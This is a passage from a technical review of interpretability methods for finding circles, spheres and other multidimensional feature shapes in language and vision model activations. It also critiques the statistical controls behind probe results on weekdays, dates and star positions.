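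The best example of a recovered circle comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier in which earlier work had found separate neurons and SAE latents for curves at different orientations. A single block of 16 coordinates stayed active at every orientation. As the curve turned through 360°, 59% of the block's variance came from a component that went around a loop once, 18% from one that went around twice, and 12% from one that went around three times. The feature therefore spans more than two dimensions, and a plot of the main circle would miss about 40% of its variance.

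For DINOv3, a larger vision model, blocks used about three dimensions on average even when 16 were available. Blocks of two to four coordinates also gave the shortest description of the activations in bits. Part of the saving comes from needing fewer bits to specify which units are active. At the sizes used in the GPT-2 comparison above, specifying which 20 of 4,096 groups are active takes about 179 bits, while specifying which 120 of 24,576 latents are active takes 1,089 bits.

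Fel and colleagues report results only for vision and image-generation models, and they suspect that block sparsity would fit language poorly if applied directly. SASA is the closest test on language models because it also selects groups by length. Its month ring shows that the principle can work in language models in at least one case.

### Mixtures of factor analysers

An activation can also be described by where it lies, without splitting it into a sum of features. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divide activation space into regions, each with a centre and a few directions of variation. They use a mixture of factor analysers (MFA), a statistical model from the 1990s. It assumes that each activation arises as follows. First, pick region k with probability π_k. Then draw a short list z of R independent numbers from a standard normal distribution, and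 set

x = μ_k + W_k z + ε

Here μ_k is the region's centre, the R columns of W_k are its directions of variation, and ε is independent noise in each coordinate. The noise has a diagonal covariance matrix Ψ that all regions share. Each region is therefore a Gaussian cloud with covariance

C_k = W_k W_kᵀ + Ψ

which is usually elongated along a few directions and thin in the others. Rotating the columns of W_k among themselves leaves the covariance unchanged, so the subspace they span is meaningful but the individual columns are not.

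The probability density of an activation is the sum over regions,

p(x) = Σ π_k N(x; μ_k, C_k)

where N is the Gaussian density. Training places the initial centres with k-means clustering, then adjusts all the parameters by gradient descent to make the observed activations as probable as possible. To decompose an activation, the researcher first computes the probability that each region produced it:

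R_k(x) = π_k N(x; μ_k, C_k) / p(x)

The position within region k is

ẑ_k = (I + W_kᵀΨ⁻¹W_k)⁻¹ W_kᵀΨ⁻¹ (x − μ_k)

This takes the offset from the centre and finds the combination of the region's directions that best explains it, giving less weight to noisy coordinates. The reconstruction is

x̂ = Σ R_k(x)(μ_k + W_k ẑ_k)

If one region has almost all the probability, this reduces to one centre plus one offset.

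Shafran and colleagues trained MFAs on activations from two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each MFA had 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, with ten directions per region, and was trained on 100 million activations. A Llama MFA with 32,000 regions has about 1.4 billion parameters in its centres and directions, over five times as many as an SAE with 32,768 latents.

Some regions were broad and others narrow. One region in Llama covered genres of fiction, and its directions separated fantasy, television comedy and detective stories. Another was centred on the word "National", and its directions separated sports leagues from committees. Many concepts spanned several regions. Of the 670 regions examined, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours. Shafran and colleagues linked nearby centres into a graph to assemble wider concepts such as emotions, so their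 method still uses a form of clustering after training.

A circle would probably need this step too. A Gaussian is densest at its centre, where a ring has no points, so an MFA with enough regions can fit the ring better by placing several regions along it. The weekdays might then appear as seven centres in a circle rather than as one region with two directions. The main experiments do not test any calendar circle.

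### Localisation and steering with regions

Shafran and colleagues compared MFAs with SAEs on a benchmark for localising the variables a model uses. In each test, a researcher selects part of the representation, intervenes on it and checks whether the model's answer changes as intended. The four variables are a place's continent, language and country, and the position of the answer in a multiple-choice question. The table gives accuracy in percent. DAS (distributed alignment search) is a strong method that learns a subspace for each variable from labelled data.

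| Model | Variable | SAE | MFA | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Continent | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| | Language | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| | Country | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| | Answer position | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Continent | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| | Language | 56.8 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
| | Country | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
| | Answer position | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

The MFA beat the SAE on every task, by 4 to 15 points. Its advantage may not come only from geometry, because Shafran and colleagues trained the MFAs for this test on the benchmark's own training examples and took the SAE scores from the benchmark's published results. Both methods also used labels to choose components, so the search was partly supervised. Ordinary PCA beat the MFA on answer position in Llama, with a score of 74.3%.

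In a further test on Gemma that used only the regions' centres and not the directions within them, accuracy on continent, language and country hardly changed, but accuracy on answer position fell from 80% to 39%. Answer position therefore depended on variation within regions, while knowing the region was enough for facts about places.

For steering, Shafran and colleagues moved an activation x towards a centre:

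x′ = (1 − α)x + αμ_k

For SAEs, they added a multiple of one decoder direction. They sampled 250 centres or latents per setting, tried 15 strengths on the prompt "I think that", and had a language model rate the text for fluency and for its match to the intended concept. The median combined score for MFAs was about twice that for SAEs in Gemma, and about a third higher in Llama except at layer 8. Direct prompting and a supervised steering method both scored higher than MFAs. The comparison used only the centres, so it supports steering towards regions but does not test the directions of variation within them.

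Fel and colleagues raise the more basic objection that an MFA treats different regions as alternatives, while a model may represent several concepts at once. Suppose an activation is the sum of perpendicular contributions 3a and 2b, and two regions describe these contributions separately. The probabilities R_k add up to 1, so giving each region a probability of one half yields 1.5a + b, which is half the required length. An MFA can represent the combination exactly by giving it a separate region, but the number of regions needed can grow quickly. Seven weekdays and 100 topics need 107 units if their contributions are added, but up to 700 regions if every pair needs its own.

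In the synthetic test with summed shapes, the MFA scored 0.38. When Fel and colleagues added the contributions of its learned subspaces without forcing the weights to sum to 1, the score rose to 0.88. The subspaces were therefore mostly right, and the original rule for combining them caused much of the error. Fel and colleagues call the new rule a heuristic because it no longer corresponds to a coherent statistical model.

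### Bilinear autoencoders

A bilinear autoencoder replaces the linear latents of an SAE with quadratic ones. Dooms and Gauderis applied it to this problem in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025), and Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) developed it in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*. In the most relevant version, latent i has the value

zᵢ = xᵀWᵢx = Σ cᵢⱼ(wⱼ·x)²

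where the wⱼ are learned directions shared by all latents, and the weights cᵢⱼ are mostly zero. If w₁ and w₂ are perpendicular directions in the plane of the weekday circle, the latent (w₁·x)² + (w₂·x)² measures squared distance from the origin in that plane. On a circle centred there, it has the same value for all seven days, so one latent can detect the whole concept without tiling. To find out which day it is, the researcher projects the activation onto w₁ and w₂.

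The autoencoder reconstructs the matrix xxᵀ, which contains the product of every pair of coordinates:

xxᵀ ≈ z₁W₁ + z₂W₂ + z₃W₃ + …

For an activation with 4,096 coordinates, this matrix has 16.8 million entries. Training avoids building it by using identities, such as the inner product of xxᵀ and yyᵀ being equal to (x·y)². A sparsity penalty encourages each latent to stay near a constant value on most tokens and depart from it on a few.

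Squaring also loses information. The activations x and −x give the same latent values, so a concept whose two ends point in opposite directions looks the same at both. Two features that are present together create a further problem:

(a + b)(a + b)ᵀ = aaᵀ + bbᵀ + abᵀ + baᵀ

The last two terms belong to neither feature alone, and the autoencoder must learn them separately or leave them as error.

Dooms and colleagues report that multidimensional shapes are common in language models and that latents combining several directions reduce reconstruction error. Autoencoders trained under different geometric constraints learned different latents but recovered the same subspace of the activations. Bhalla and colleagues similarly found that a manifold's geometry is more stable than the latents that describe it. In Qwen 3.5, one latent was selectively active on years and another on words related to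 the United States. Both examples were hand-picked, and neither tests the method on a known circle.

### Partitions without an autoencoder

Shafran and colleagues cite an unsupervised objective by Huang and Hahn (2025) that partitions activation space into subspaces without an autoencoder. If these subspaces are orthogonal, their dimensions can add up to at most the dimension of the whole space. GPT-2's 768 dimensions would then hold at most 384 planes, far fewer than if the planes only had to be almost orthogonal.

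In a simpler experiment, Dalili and Mahdavi allowed subspaces to overlap. They grouped GPT-2 activations into 256 clusters with k-means, fitted a 16-dimensional PCA to each, and rebuilt new activations from up to 16 of these local subspaces. This captured 84.0% of the variance, compared with 74.5% for a single PCA with 256 dimensions. Local subspaces thus describe activations more efficiently, but Dalili and Mahdavi did not check whether any subspace corresponds to a concept.

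### Choosing a method

| Method | Fixed in advance | Concepts present together | Known circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group SAE | Group size, number of groups | Added together | Months and weekdays, each spread over many latents |
| SASA | Group size, number of groups, number active | Added together | Months, in one Mistral group |
| Block-sparse featurizer | Block size, number of blocks, sparsity | Added together | Curve orientation, in a vision model |
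| MFA | Number of regions, directions per region | Alternatives, unless a combination has its own region | No calendar test in the main experiments |
| Bilinear autoencoder | Number of latents and shared directions, sparsity | Added, with cross terms | None among the featured examples |

For a layer that already has a good SAE, clustering its latents is still the first step that takes the least compute. None of the comparisons above tests learned groups against clusters found by Engels and colleagues' procedure, so it is unclear how much retraining would help. If a new model is worth training, SASA has the best evidence for finding circles in language models. Its groups should be somewhat wider than the expected feature, because a group that is too narrow must split the feature, while a wide one can still be examined with PCA. However, when the number of active coordinates is fixed, fewer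 groups can be active at once if they are wider, and GPT-2's reconstruction scores generally fell as the groups grew from two coordinates to eight. An MFA is more useful for mapping broad topics or steering towards them, especially when one topic dominates each activation.

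## Probing for a shape chosen in advance

The methods so far need no labels. A researcher who has labels and a guess about the geometry can test the guess directly. For the weekdays, the researcher assigns each day a point on a circle and fits a linear probe that maps labelled activations to those points. The probe takes little compute and needs no sparse autoencoder, but a good fit is hard to interpret because a probe with enough input dimensions can map almost any arrangement of the seven days onto a circle.

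### The circular probe

Engels and colleagues used prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", with every weekday and every duration from one to seven days, which makes 49 prompts. They took the activation x at the weekday token and reduced it with PCA to its coordinates on the top five principal components. If W is the matrix of those five directions, the probe is the matrix P, with two rows and five columns, that minimises the sum over all prompts of

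‖PWx − circle(α)‖², with circle(α) = (cos 2πα/7, sin 2πα/7)

Here α is the number of the day, from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday. The target for Monday is (1, 0), for Tuesday (0.62, 0.78) and for Wednesday (−0.22, 0.97). For months, 12 replaces 7 and there are 144 prompts. The PCA step is there to limit overfitting. Without it, a probe on Mistral 7B's 4,096-coordinate activations would have 4,096 weights per output and could normally fit any 49 targets exactly.

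In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B. At the token that names the day or month, they recovered the circle across layers. At the last token of the prompt, where the model produces the answer, they could not reliably find a circle for the answer before layers 22 to 25, although they found information about the answer from layer 18 with other tests.

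Circular probes can also fail completely. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) describes a probe that maps the token embeddings of the numbers from 0 to 999 onto a circle by their last digit. It identified the last digit of 84% of test numbers in a transformer trained on nine-digit addition, but only 11% in one trained on three-digit addition, close to the 10% expected by chance.

### How well random points fit a circle

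Five components are still a lot for seven days. The 49 prompts yield only seven centroids, which span at most six dimensions once their mean is subtracted. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) note in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* that, in general, V values leave at most V − 1 directions.

The same limit applies to the targets. The seven cosines add up to zero, and lists of seven numbers that add up to zero form a six-dimensional space. A probe on five components can reproduce every list in a five-dimensional part of that space. If the model had placed the weekdays at random, this part would have a random orientation and would contain, on average, 5/6 of the variance of the cosines and 5/6 of the variance of the sines. The probe's expected R² (the share of the targets' variance that it explains) would therefore be 83%, even with no circle in the model. In over a third of random arrangements,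 R² would exceed 90%.

With k components and V values, the expected figure is k/(V − 1):

| Components | 7 weekdays | 12 months | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 18% | 2% |
| 5 | 83% | 45% | 5% |
| 6 | 100% | 55% | 6% |

Adding prompts does not change these figures, because there would still be only seven centroids. A thousand more sentences about Monday would only locate its centroid more precisely.

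Engels and colleagues also saw the weekday circle in PCA plots made without labels, so the calculation does not undermine the circle itself. Seven random points have a 1 in 360 chance of appearing in calendar order around their centre, in either direction. For twelve months the chance is about 1 in 20 million. Checking all six planes formed by four components raises the weekday chance to at most 1 in 60. An ordered plot made without labels is therefore better evidence of a circle than a high R² from the probe. Engels and colleagues also fitted a circular probe inside the plane they had found by clustering SAE latents, where randomly placed days would give an average R² of only 33%.

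### Held-out values and shuffled labels

Researchers usually guard against overfitting by testing a probe on examples it has not seen. But if they split the prompts at random, every day of the week will appear in both the training and test sets. A good test score then shows that the probe can identify the seven days in new sentences, which it could do even if the model's representations of the days did not form a circle.

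A stricter test leaves out every prompt about one day, trains on the other six days and checks where the probe puts the missing one. Suppose the model represents the days as seven vectors of equal length, all at right angles to one another. A probe on five components fits the six training days perfectly. The missing day's vector is at right angles to every difference between the training days, so the probe assigns it the average of their targets. Since all seven targets add up to zero, this average points in the opposite direction from the correct target and is one sixth as long. The probe therefore puts Monday between Thursday and Friday, an error of 180°. If the days form a ring, it should instead put Monday between Sunday and Tuesday. Noise can spoil that prediction when the probe uses five components, because five weights and an offset are enough to fit six training days exactly, so two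 or three components are safer.

Numbers make this test easier because there are many of them. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) describes probes, built from sine waves, that decode numbers from the activations of six language models. The training, validation and test sets contain different numbers, so a probe cannot succeed by memorising its training numbers.

Shuffled labels provide another control, but what they test depends on how the researcher shuffles them. If each prompt receives a random day, the labels no longer correspond to the activations. Real labels will beat this control whenever the activations distinguish the days, whatever their arrangement. Testing the arrangement requires keeping each day's prompts together and swapping the names of the groups, so that all the "Monday" prompts become "Thursday", for example. Rotations and reflections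 leave a circle unchanged, so there are only 360 distinct ways to do this for weekdays. The p-value therefore can't fall below 1/360, or about 0.003, even for a perfect circle.

The result also depends on which shapes the researcher tests for. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on ordinary sums, using every period from 1 to 150. A period of 10 puts 4, 14 and 24 at the same point on the circle. The probes worked reliably for periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. When they applied these probes to questions about weekdays and months, they found circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10 at layer 18, where the circular probe for the answer had failed. A researcher who tried only periods of 7 and 12 could have concluded that there was no circle at that layer.

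### Supervised multidimensional scaling

Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, extend the idea from circles to any shape that can be defined by distances between labels. The researcher chooses a distance d(yᵢ, yⱼ) for every pair of labels. The method then looks for a matrix W that projects the activations into a few dimensions and makes the distances between them match:

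L = Σ (‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² − d(yᵢ, yⱼ)²)²

The sum runs over all pairs of examples. For dates, y runs from 0 on 1 January to 1 on 31 December. The table below lists four of the distance functions, where δ = |yᵢ − yⱼ|. Its last three columns give the distance from 1 January to each date.

| Shape | Distance | 1 April | 1 July | 31 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | δ | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Semicircle | 2 sin(πδ/2) | 0.77 | 1.41 | 2 |
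| Circle | 2 sin(π min(δ, 1 − δ)) | 1.41 | 2 | 0 |
| Clusters | 0 if the labels are equal, otherwise 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the circle places late December next to early January. Tiblias and colleagues also use versions of the line and semicircle that replace each label with its logarithm, and a second version of the circle for discrete steps.

Minimising L directly takes a lot of computation, so in practice the method has two stages. First, classical multidimensional scaling, which reconstructs the positions of points from the distances between them, turns the label distances into target coordinates. Then ridge regression, a linear fit with a penalty on large weights, predicts those coordinates from the activations. For a circle, the targets are again points on a circle, so the method amounts to a circular probe that uses the ridge penalty instead of PCA to limit overfitting.

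The score is the stress on held-out examples:

S = Σ (‖Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ‖ − d(yᵢ, yⱼ))² / Σ d(yᵢ, yⱼ)²

A perfect match has a stress of 0, and a projection that puts every point in the same place has a stress of 1. Tiblias and colleagues report −log S, so higher scores are better. A score of 2.3 corresponds to a stress of 0.10, which means distances are typically off by about a third of the typical distance.

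### Dates, durations and seasons

Each prompt in the study describes three people and asks a question about them. One states when each of them took a bus and ends with "The first person that took a bus was". Others involve durations, how often something happens, times of day or historical events. Tiblias and colleagues tried seven shapes at every layer of several Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, projecting the activations into three dimensions. These are some of the scores for Llama 3.2 3B (instruction-tuned) at the last token of the prompt:

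| Shape | Dates | Durations | Dates, with a question about the season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 1.85 | 1.87 | 6.31 |
| Logarithmic line | 1.23 | 2.94 | 6.23 |
| Semicircle | 2.15 | 2.10 | 6.55 |
| Circle | 2.27 | 1.87 | 6.52 |
| Clusters | 0.46 | 1.16 | 6.85 |

Dates fit a circle best, and durations fit a logarithmic line, on which the step from one day to two is as long as the step from one year to two. Nearly all the other models had the same best fits. Tiblias and colleagues caution that the durations in their dataset, which run from one day to four years, were spaced roughly logarithmically, so they can't tell whether the logarithmic fit comes from the models or from the dataset.

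In the right-hand column, the prompts state dates as before but ask who did something in a particular season. Four clusters now score best, which Tiblias and colleagues interpret as the model reshaping the circle to suit the question. The high scores show that the activations separate the four seasons cleanly, but they show little about how the four groups are arranged, because four centroids span only three dimensions and a linear map into three dimensions can generally move them into any arrangement. This is why the line and circle also score above 6. The date circle may also still be present in directions that this probe discards.

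The problem is worse with two labels. When the question was whether a month is warm or cold, six of the seven shapes had identical scores. The circle failed only because it puts the labels 0 and 1 at the same point.

Tiblias and colleagues shuffled the labels to check that the method does not create structure. On durations, with starting date and length as a two-dimensional label, Llama 3.2 3B scored 2.17 with the true labels and 0.47 with shuffled ones, which correspond to stress values of 0.11 and 0.63. For time of day, shuffling lowered the score by only 0.22 in Llama and 0.07 in Qwen, so there was hardly any circle at the end of those prompts, although there was a clear one at the token that states the time.

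This control breaks up the groups of examples that share a label, so it tests whether the information is present but provides little evidence about the shape. The held-out examples have a similar limitation. The duration prompts use fewer than 40 expressions, so most held-out examples contain one from the training set. For dates, if a model had twelve unrelated directions, one for each month, and ignored the day of the month, a linear probe could still place each month at its proper point on a circle. The remaining error would be about nine days, giving a score of around 4.5, well above the measured scores of about 2 to 3. Holding out whole months would rule out this explanation.

 

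### Close scores and unequal baselines

Rival shapes often have close scores. With ordinary cross-validation, Tiblias and colleagues usually could not distinguish the best shape from the next two or three. They then drew 500 random resamples of the data, and the best shape became statistically distinct in every task except the one with two labels. Resampling the same activations shows that a ranking is stable, but it can also make a very small difference statistically significant.

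The score also favours some shapes. If a probe has learned nothing and scatters the held-out points in a random bell-shaped cloud of the best possible size, its expected score is about 1.0 when the target is a circle but only 0.55 when it is a line. This is because distances between random points vary less, relative to their average, in two dimensions than in one. The shuffled-label results are consistent with this, ranging from 0.81 to 1.00 for the circle on dates and from 0.45 to 0.52 for the logarithmic line on durations.

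On dates, the circle beat the line by 0.41 to 0.60 in the four instruction-tuned models included in the resampling, about the same as its advantage with shuffled labels. It beat the semicircle by only 0.12 to 0.23. A fairer comparison would measure each shape against its own shuffled-label score. The logarithmic line's win on durations is more secure in this respect, since it beat the circle despite its lower baseline.

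### Comparing shapes by their evidence

Kumar and colleagues compare shapes with Bayesian statistics instead. For each shape, they compute the probability of the observed activations, averaged over all the ways the shape could be stretched and oriented. This average, called the evidence, penalises a shape for flexibility it does not need to fit the activations. A shape's evidence must be at least about 150 times that of a cubic curve, which has no periodic part. The required factor is higher when the concept has six or fewer values, because almost any shape fits so few values.

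They applied the test to two-digit addition and multiplication in three models, for quantities such as the digits, the carries and the sum. A ribbon, which is a helix whose radius changes with the value, had the highest evidence in 1,208 of 1,457 fits, a torus in 230, and a circle in only 4. This is consistent with the weekday results, because the numbers from 0 to 99, unlike weekdays, do not wrap around.

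The ribbon's success also depends partly on sample size. The ribbon describes each value with five features, while the cubic curve uses three. If the model placed ten digits at random, five features would explain on average 5/9 of the variance between their centroids, and three would explain 3/9. Because the centroids are computed from thousands of arithmetic problems, the difference could easily exceed the required factor. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that exceeding this factor is not decisive. For their strictest grade, they also require a low held-out error, stable results and success in a comparison with shuffled labels.

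Kumar and colleagues added a control that most probing studies lack. In 23 × 17 = 391, the product of the units digits, 3 × 7 = 21, determines the last digit of the answer, so a probe for the last digit may be detecting that product instead. They therefore removed the directions of related concepts, which they had listed in advance, and fitted the shapes again. They counted a shape as belonging to the concept only if its lead over the cubic curve grew. By this strict rule, 81% of 1,330 shapes came from related concepts.

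The calendar has similar confounds. In the northern hemisphere, day length peaks in June and temperature about a month later, so separate one-dimensional features for day length and temperature would trace an ellipse over the year. A linear probe can stretch that ellipse into a circle of dates.

### Cities and the night sky

A shape chosen in advance can have more than one intrinsic dimension. Tiblias and colleagues compared a flat map, a cylinder, a sphere and distances along the Earth's surface, using prompts about where people live. The sphere fitted best in all three models, scoring 2.14 to 2.29, compared with 1.98 to 2.12 for the runner-up. These leads are modest, and the sphere has an advantage because a probe that had learned nothing would still score about 1.4 on points spread evenly over a sphere.

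*Sky sphere representation in language models* (Berdnikov and Liokumovich, 2026) makes a stronger case for a sphere. In July 2026, Berdnikov and Liokumovich tested seven open-weight models with 32 to 235 billion parameters on 188 objects: 85 bright stars, all 88 constellations, and 15 galaxies, nebulae and star clusters. They inserted each name into 25 prompts that don't mention coordinates, such as "the closest constellation to X is". They fitted a linear map from the top principal components at the last token to the object's position on a unit sphere.

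They predicted each object's position with a regression fitted to the other objects. This matters more for probes on many components, because if the 188 objects were placed at random, a probe on 128 components would still explain 68% of the variance in the positions it was fitted to, while a probe on eight would explain only about 4%. In six of the seven models, the eight-component probe's highest R² on left-out objects was between 65% and 85%, and its lowest median angular error was between 12° and 21°, compared with 90° for random guesses. A typical constellation has a radius of 10° to 15°, so the best predictions usually landed in or near the right constellation.

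Leaving out one object is still a fairly lenient test. When the probe has to place the star Betelgeuse, its training data includes the constellation Orion and Orion's other bright stars. Leaving out a whole region of the sky would show whether the probe has found a global sphere or relies on an object's close neighbours.

Berdnikov and Liokumovich also checked whether the model might represent the sky as a flat chart. Astronomers give positions as declination, which resembles latitude, and right ascension, which resembles longitude and jumps from 360° back to 0°. Two stars just either side of the jump are close together in the sky but at opposite edges of a flat chart. The researchers modelled the squared distances between activations as a weighted sum of distances along each coordinate of the sphere and the chart. The weight for right ascension was zero or negative, while the sphere's coordinates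 remained important. This is direct evidence of curvature, which the comparison of cities does not provide.

They also found no three-dimensional map of space. A star's distance from the centre of the fitted sphere had no consistent relation to its real distance from Earth. Distance from the centre depended more on the type of object, with constellations farther out than stars.

The result depends heavily on the prompts. Berdnikov and Liokumovich began with a more varied set and kept the kinds that performed better, which ask what is close to an object and make clear that they mean the night sky. On generic prompts such as "the temperature of X is", the signal in the top eight components was almost zero, and in the top 32 it was weak and faded in later layers. The published scores therefore reflect favourable prompts. They also leave open whether the sphere comes from a stored map or from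 names that often appear together in text. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) derives a similar geometry for US states from a simple model in which states that are farther apart are mentioned together less often.

Berdnikov and Liokumovich say that, to their knowledge, their sphere is the first curved feature manifold of more than one dimension that does not reduce to simpler parts. That claim is too strong because the spherical fit for cities came earlier, although the night sky offers better evidence of a curved surface than cities do.

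The seventh model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, had a much weaker sphere, and putting the prompts into the chat format it was trained on weakened the sphere further. But when asked for coordinates, the model located more than 70% of the objects it was tested on to within 1°, about as well as the other reasoning models. A model can therefore give accurate star positions without having a sphere that this probe can find. Even in models that have a sphere, it is far less precise than their answers, and Berdnikov and Liokumovich leave open what the models use it for.

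## Learning the shape from labelled activations

A probe with a fixed target can only test shapes that a researcher has thought of. Several other methods use labels only to mark which value each activation carries, and derive the shape from the data. In the simplest, a researcher averages the activations that share a value and applies PCA to the resulting centroids. Averaging removes much of the unrelated content. If 1,000 "Monday" tokens come from unrelated sentences, the random variation in their mean is about 32 times smaller than in a single activation.

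### PCA on centroids

In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) applied this method to five ordered variables in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 4B. For each variable and layer, they trained linear probes on 4,000 activations and tested them on another 1,000. The table gives the range of the best test scores across the three models, and the number of principal components needed to explain 90% of the variance among the centroids. The last column gives the number that would be needed if all the centroids were equally far apart, as they would be if each value had its own unrelated direction.

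| Variable | Values | Text | Best probe score | Components | If unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket nesting depth | 0–10 | 3,000 samples, half synthetic | 53–57% | 1 | 9 |
| Indentation level in Python code | 0–5 | 3,000 samples | 94–95% | 2–3 | 5 |
| Column in a table | 0–8 | 2,000 synthetic tables | 98–100% | 1 | 8 |
| Row in a table | 0–14 | The same tables | 75–82% | 1–4 | 13 |
| Size of a number (digits after the first) | 0–8 | 5,000 web texts | R² of 0.54–0.69 | 4–5 | 8 |

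All five variables need fewer components than unrelated values would, so the centroids share some structure. A single dominant component does not show that the centroids form an ordered line, so it is not enough to establish that bracket depth and table columns are one-dimensional manifolds, as Bassi and Tomar describe them. At layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B, the centroids for bracket depths 2 to 10 point in nearly the same direction, and depth 0 stands apart. If ten centroids coincided and the eleventh lay elsewhere, the first component would explain all of the variance, even though the model would only be distinguishing text inside brackets from text outside them.

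A similar problem may affect Qwen3 4B. For indentation and table rows, the first component's share of the variance jumps to almost 100% in its middle layers but stays much lower in the Gemma models. Bassi and Tomar interpret the jump as a collapse to one dimension, but one outlying centroid could also cause it. In many language models, the first token of a text has a far larger activation than any other token. First tokens usually have indentation 0, so they could pull the centroid for that label away from the others.

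The probes also overfit. On bracket depth, they score at least 99% on the training activations but at most 57% on new ones. For the size of numbers in Gemma 2 9B, the probe has only 4,000 training examples for activations with 3,584 coordinates, and its test R² falls to −2.92 in one layer, compared with 0 for always guessing the mean.

For the two Gemma models, Bassi and Tomar also plotted tuning curves, which show the mean activation of an SAE latent at each value. They took the 20 latents whose curves varied most and called a latent selective if its peak was more than three times its mean. In the best layer of Gemma 2 2B, 15 of the 20 bracket latents were selective. Of the 20 latents for number size, 12 were selective, but none rose or fell steadily with size.

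These counts are hard to compare across variables because the threshold is stricter for variables with fewer values. A latent that is equally active at two of the six indentation levels peaks at exactly three times its mean and fails the test, while one that is equally active at three of the eleven bracket depths passes. The sharpest bracket latent, which is active at depth 0, is also among the top 20 for other variables. Bassi and Tomar found that all such shared latents mainly detect the value 0, and describe them as marking the beginning of a structure. This fits the view that much of the bracket geometry comes from one outlier.

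To test whether the centroid directions carry the information, they replaced a token's coordinates on the top three components with those of a token that had a different value, then reran the probe. For indentation in Gemma 2 9B, accuracy fell from 95% to 28%, while swapping along three random directions changed it by 0.1 points. They report that the ratio between the two effects is above 28 in every case, but their figures for the size of numbers in Qwen3 4B, 22.2 and 3.10, give a ratio of about 7.

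The random control is also very easy to beat, because three random directions out of 3,584 hold less than 0.1% of the variance on average, so swapping them could hardly matter. A harder control would swap three directions that have as much variance as the centroid directions but no known link to the label. Bassi and Tomar also note that they tested only what a probe can read, not whether the model's output changes.

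### Arches and waves from any smooth order

Even a clean curve of centroids is weaker evidence than it looks, because PCA usually bends ordered items into an arch when neighbours resemble each other. Statisticians call this the horseshoe effect. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, explained it using 669 votes from 2005 in the US House of Representatives. They measured the distance between each pair of 401 members by how often the two disagreed. A three-dimensional plot of these distances contained two horseshoes, one for each party, which they could explain by placing the members of each party along a single left-to-right line.

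In their model, the items lie at evenly spaced positions x between 0 and 1, and the dissimilarity between items at x and y is 1 − exp(−|x − y|). This is close to the true distance for neighbours but grows more slowly for items that are far apart. The first two coordinates of the plot are then approximately proportional to

sin(3.67(x − ½)) and cos(6.39(x − ½))

apart from a constant in the second. The first runs from one end of the order to the other, while the second rises to a peak in the middle and falls again. Together they trace an arch, although the items lie on a straight line. Diaconis and colleagues add that the matrix behind this calculation belongs to a class for which the first coordinate can always be taken as increasing and the second as having a single peak. They suggest that this may explain why horseshoes are so common.

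The plot can be misleading even for a simple counting code. Suppose a model represented a count by adding a new perpendicular direction of fixed length for each unit, so that 3 was v₁ + v₂ + v₃. The points would span as many dimensions as there are steps, and no step would have any relation to another. On a long scale, with x running from 0 at one end to 1 at the other, component k would still follow the wave cos(kπx) and explain a share 6/(π²k²) of the variance, which is 61% for the first component, 15% for the second and 7% for the third. The points would trace an arch in the first two components and a twisting curve in the first three, and the first six would explain 91% of the variance.

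A cyclic order produces a circle in the same way. Suppose seven weekday vectors of equal length have a cosine similarity of 0.5 with their neighbours and 0 with the other days. They span seven dimensions, but they form a circle when projected onto their first two principal components, which explain 65% of the variance. A weekday circle in a PCA plot therefore shows that the model represents neighbouring days similarly and that the order wraps around, but not that the model stores the day as an angle in a plane.

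Biologists have encountered the same patterns. *Systematic analysis on the horse-shoe-like effect in PCA plots of scRNA-seq data* (2024) reports wave-shaped leading components in a mathematical model and in simulated data, and examines them in gene-activity measurements from human embryos. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* (2016) describes another source of waves. If many neurons follow one bell-shaped signal with slightly different delays, PCA produces extra components that resemble the signal's derivatives. In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023), Dyer and Kording warn more generally that the intuitive reading of such plots can be wrong.

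Bhalla and colleagues point out that neighbours in language models may resemble each other because of the statistics of the training text. A curve can therefore reflect a real regularity even if the model does not use the curve to compute.

### Explanation via regression

PCA can also hide a shape when other variables dominate the leading components. In prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", the activation at the last token can depend on the starting day, the duration and the answer. Engels and colleagues found no clear pattern for the answer in the leading components there. They therefore used a method they call explanation via regression. The researcher chooses functions g₁, g₂ and so on of the prompt t, and fits the activation as

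x ≈ c + g₁(t)a₁ + g₂(t)a₂ + …

where the vectors c, a₁, a₂ and so on come from linear regression. The researcher then subtracts the fitted part and looks for a pattern in what is left. Engels and colleagues used 14 functions, one for each starting day and one for each duration, with the value 1 if the prompt contained that day or duration and 0 otherwise. At layer 25 of Mistral 7B, the first two principal components of the remainder formed a very clear circle for the answer.

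This works so well because every starting day occurs once with every duration. The seven prompts that start on Monday therefore have seven different answers, and their average includes each answer equally. The same is true for every other starting day and every duration, so subtracting the effects of the starting day and the duration removes none of the differences between answers. With an incomplete set of prompts, the regression could remove some of these differences.

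The residual circle is also better evidence than an ordinary PCA plot because the regression has removed everything that depends on the starting day alone or the duration alone. What remains can follow the answer only if the model has combined the two. The circle follows the correct answers, although Mistral's top answer is correct for only 31 of the 49 prompts. Thirteen of its 18 errors are one day early, so a plot based on the model's own answers might look similar.

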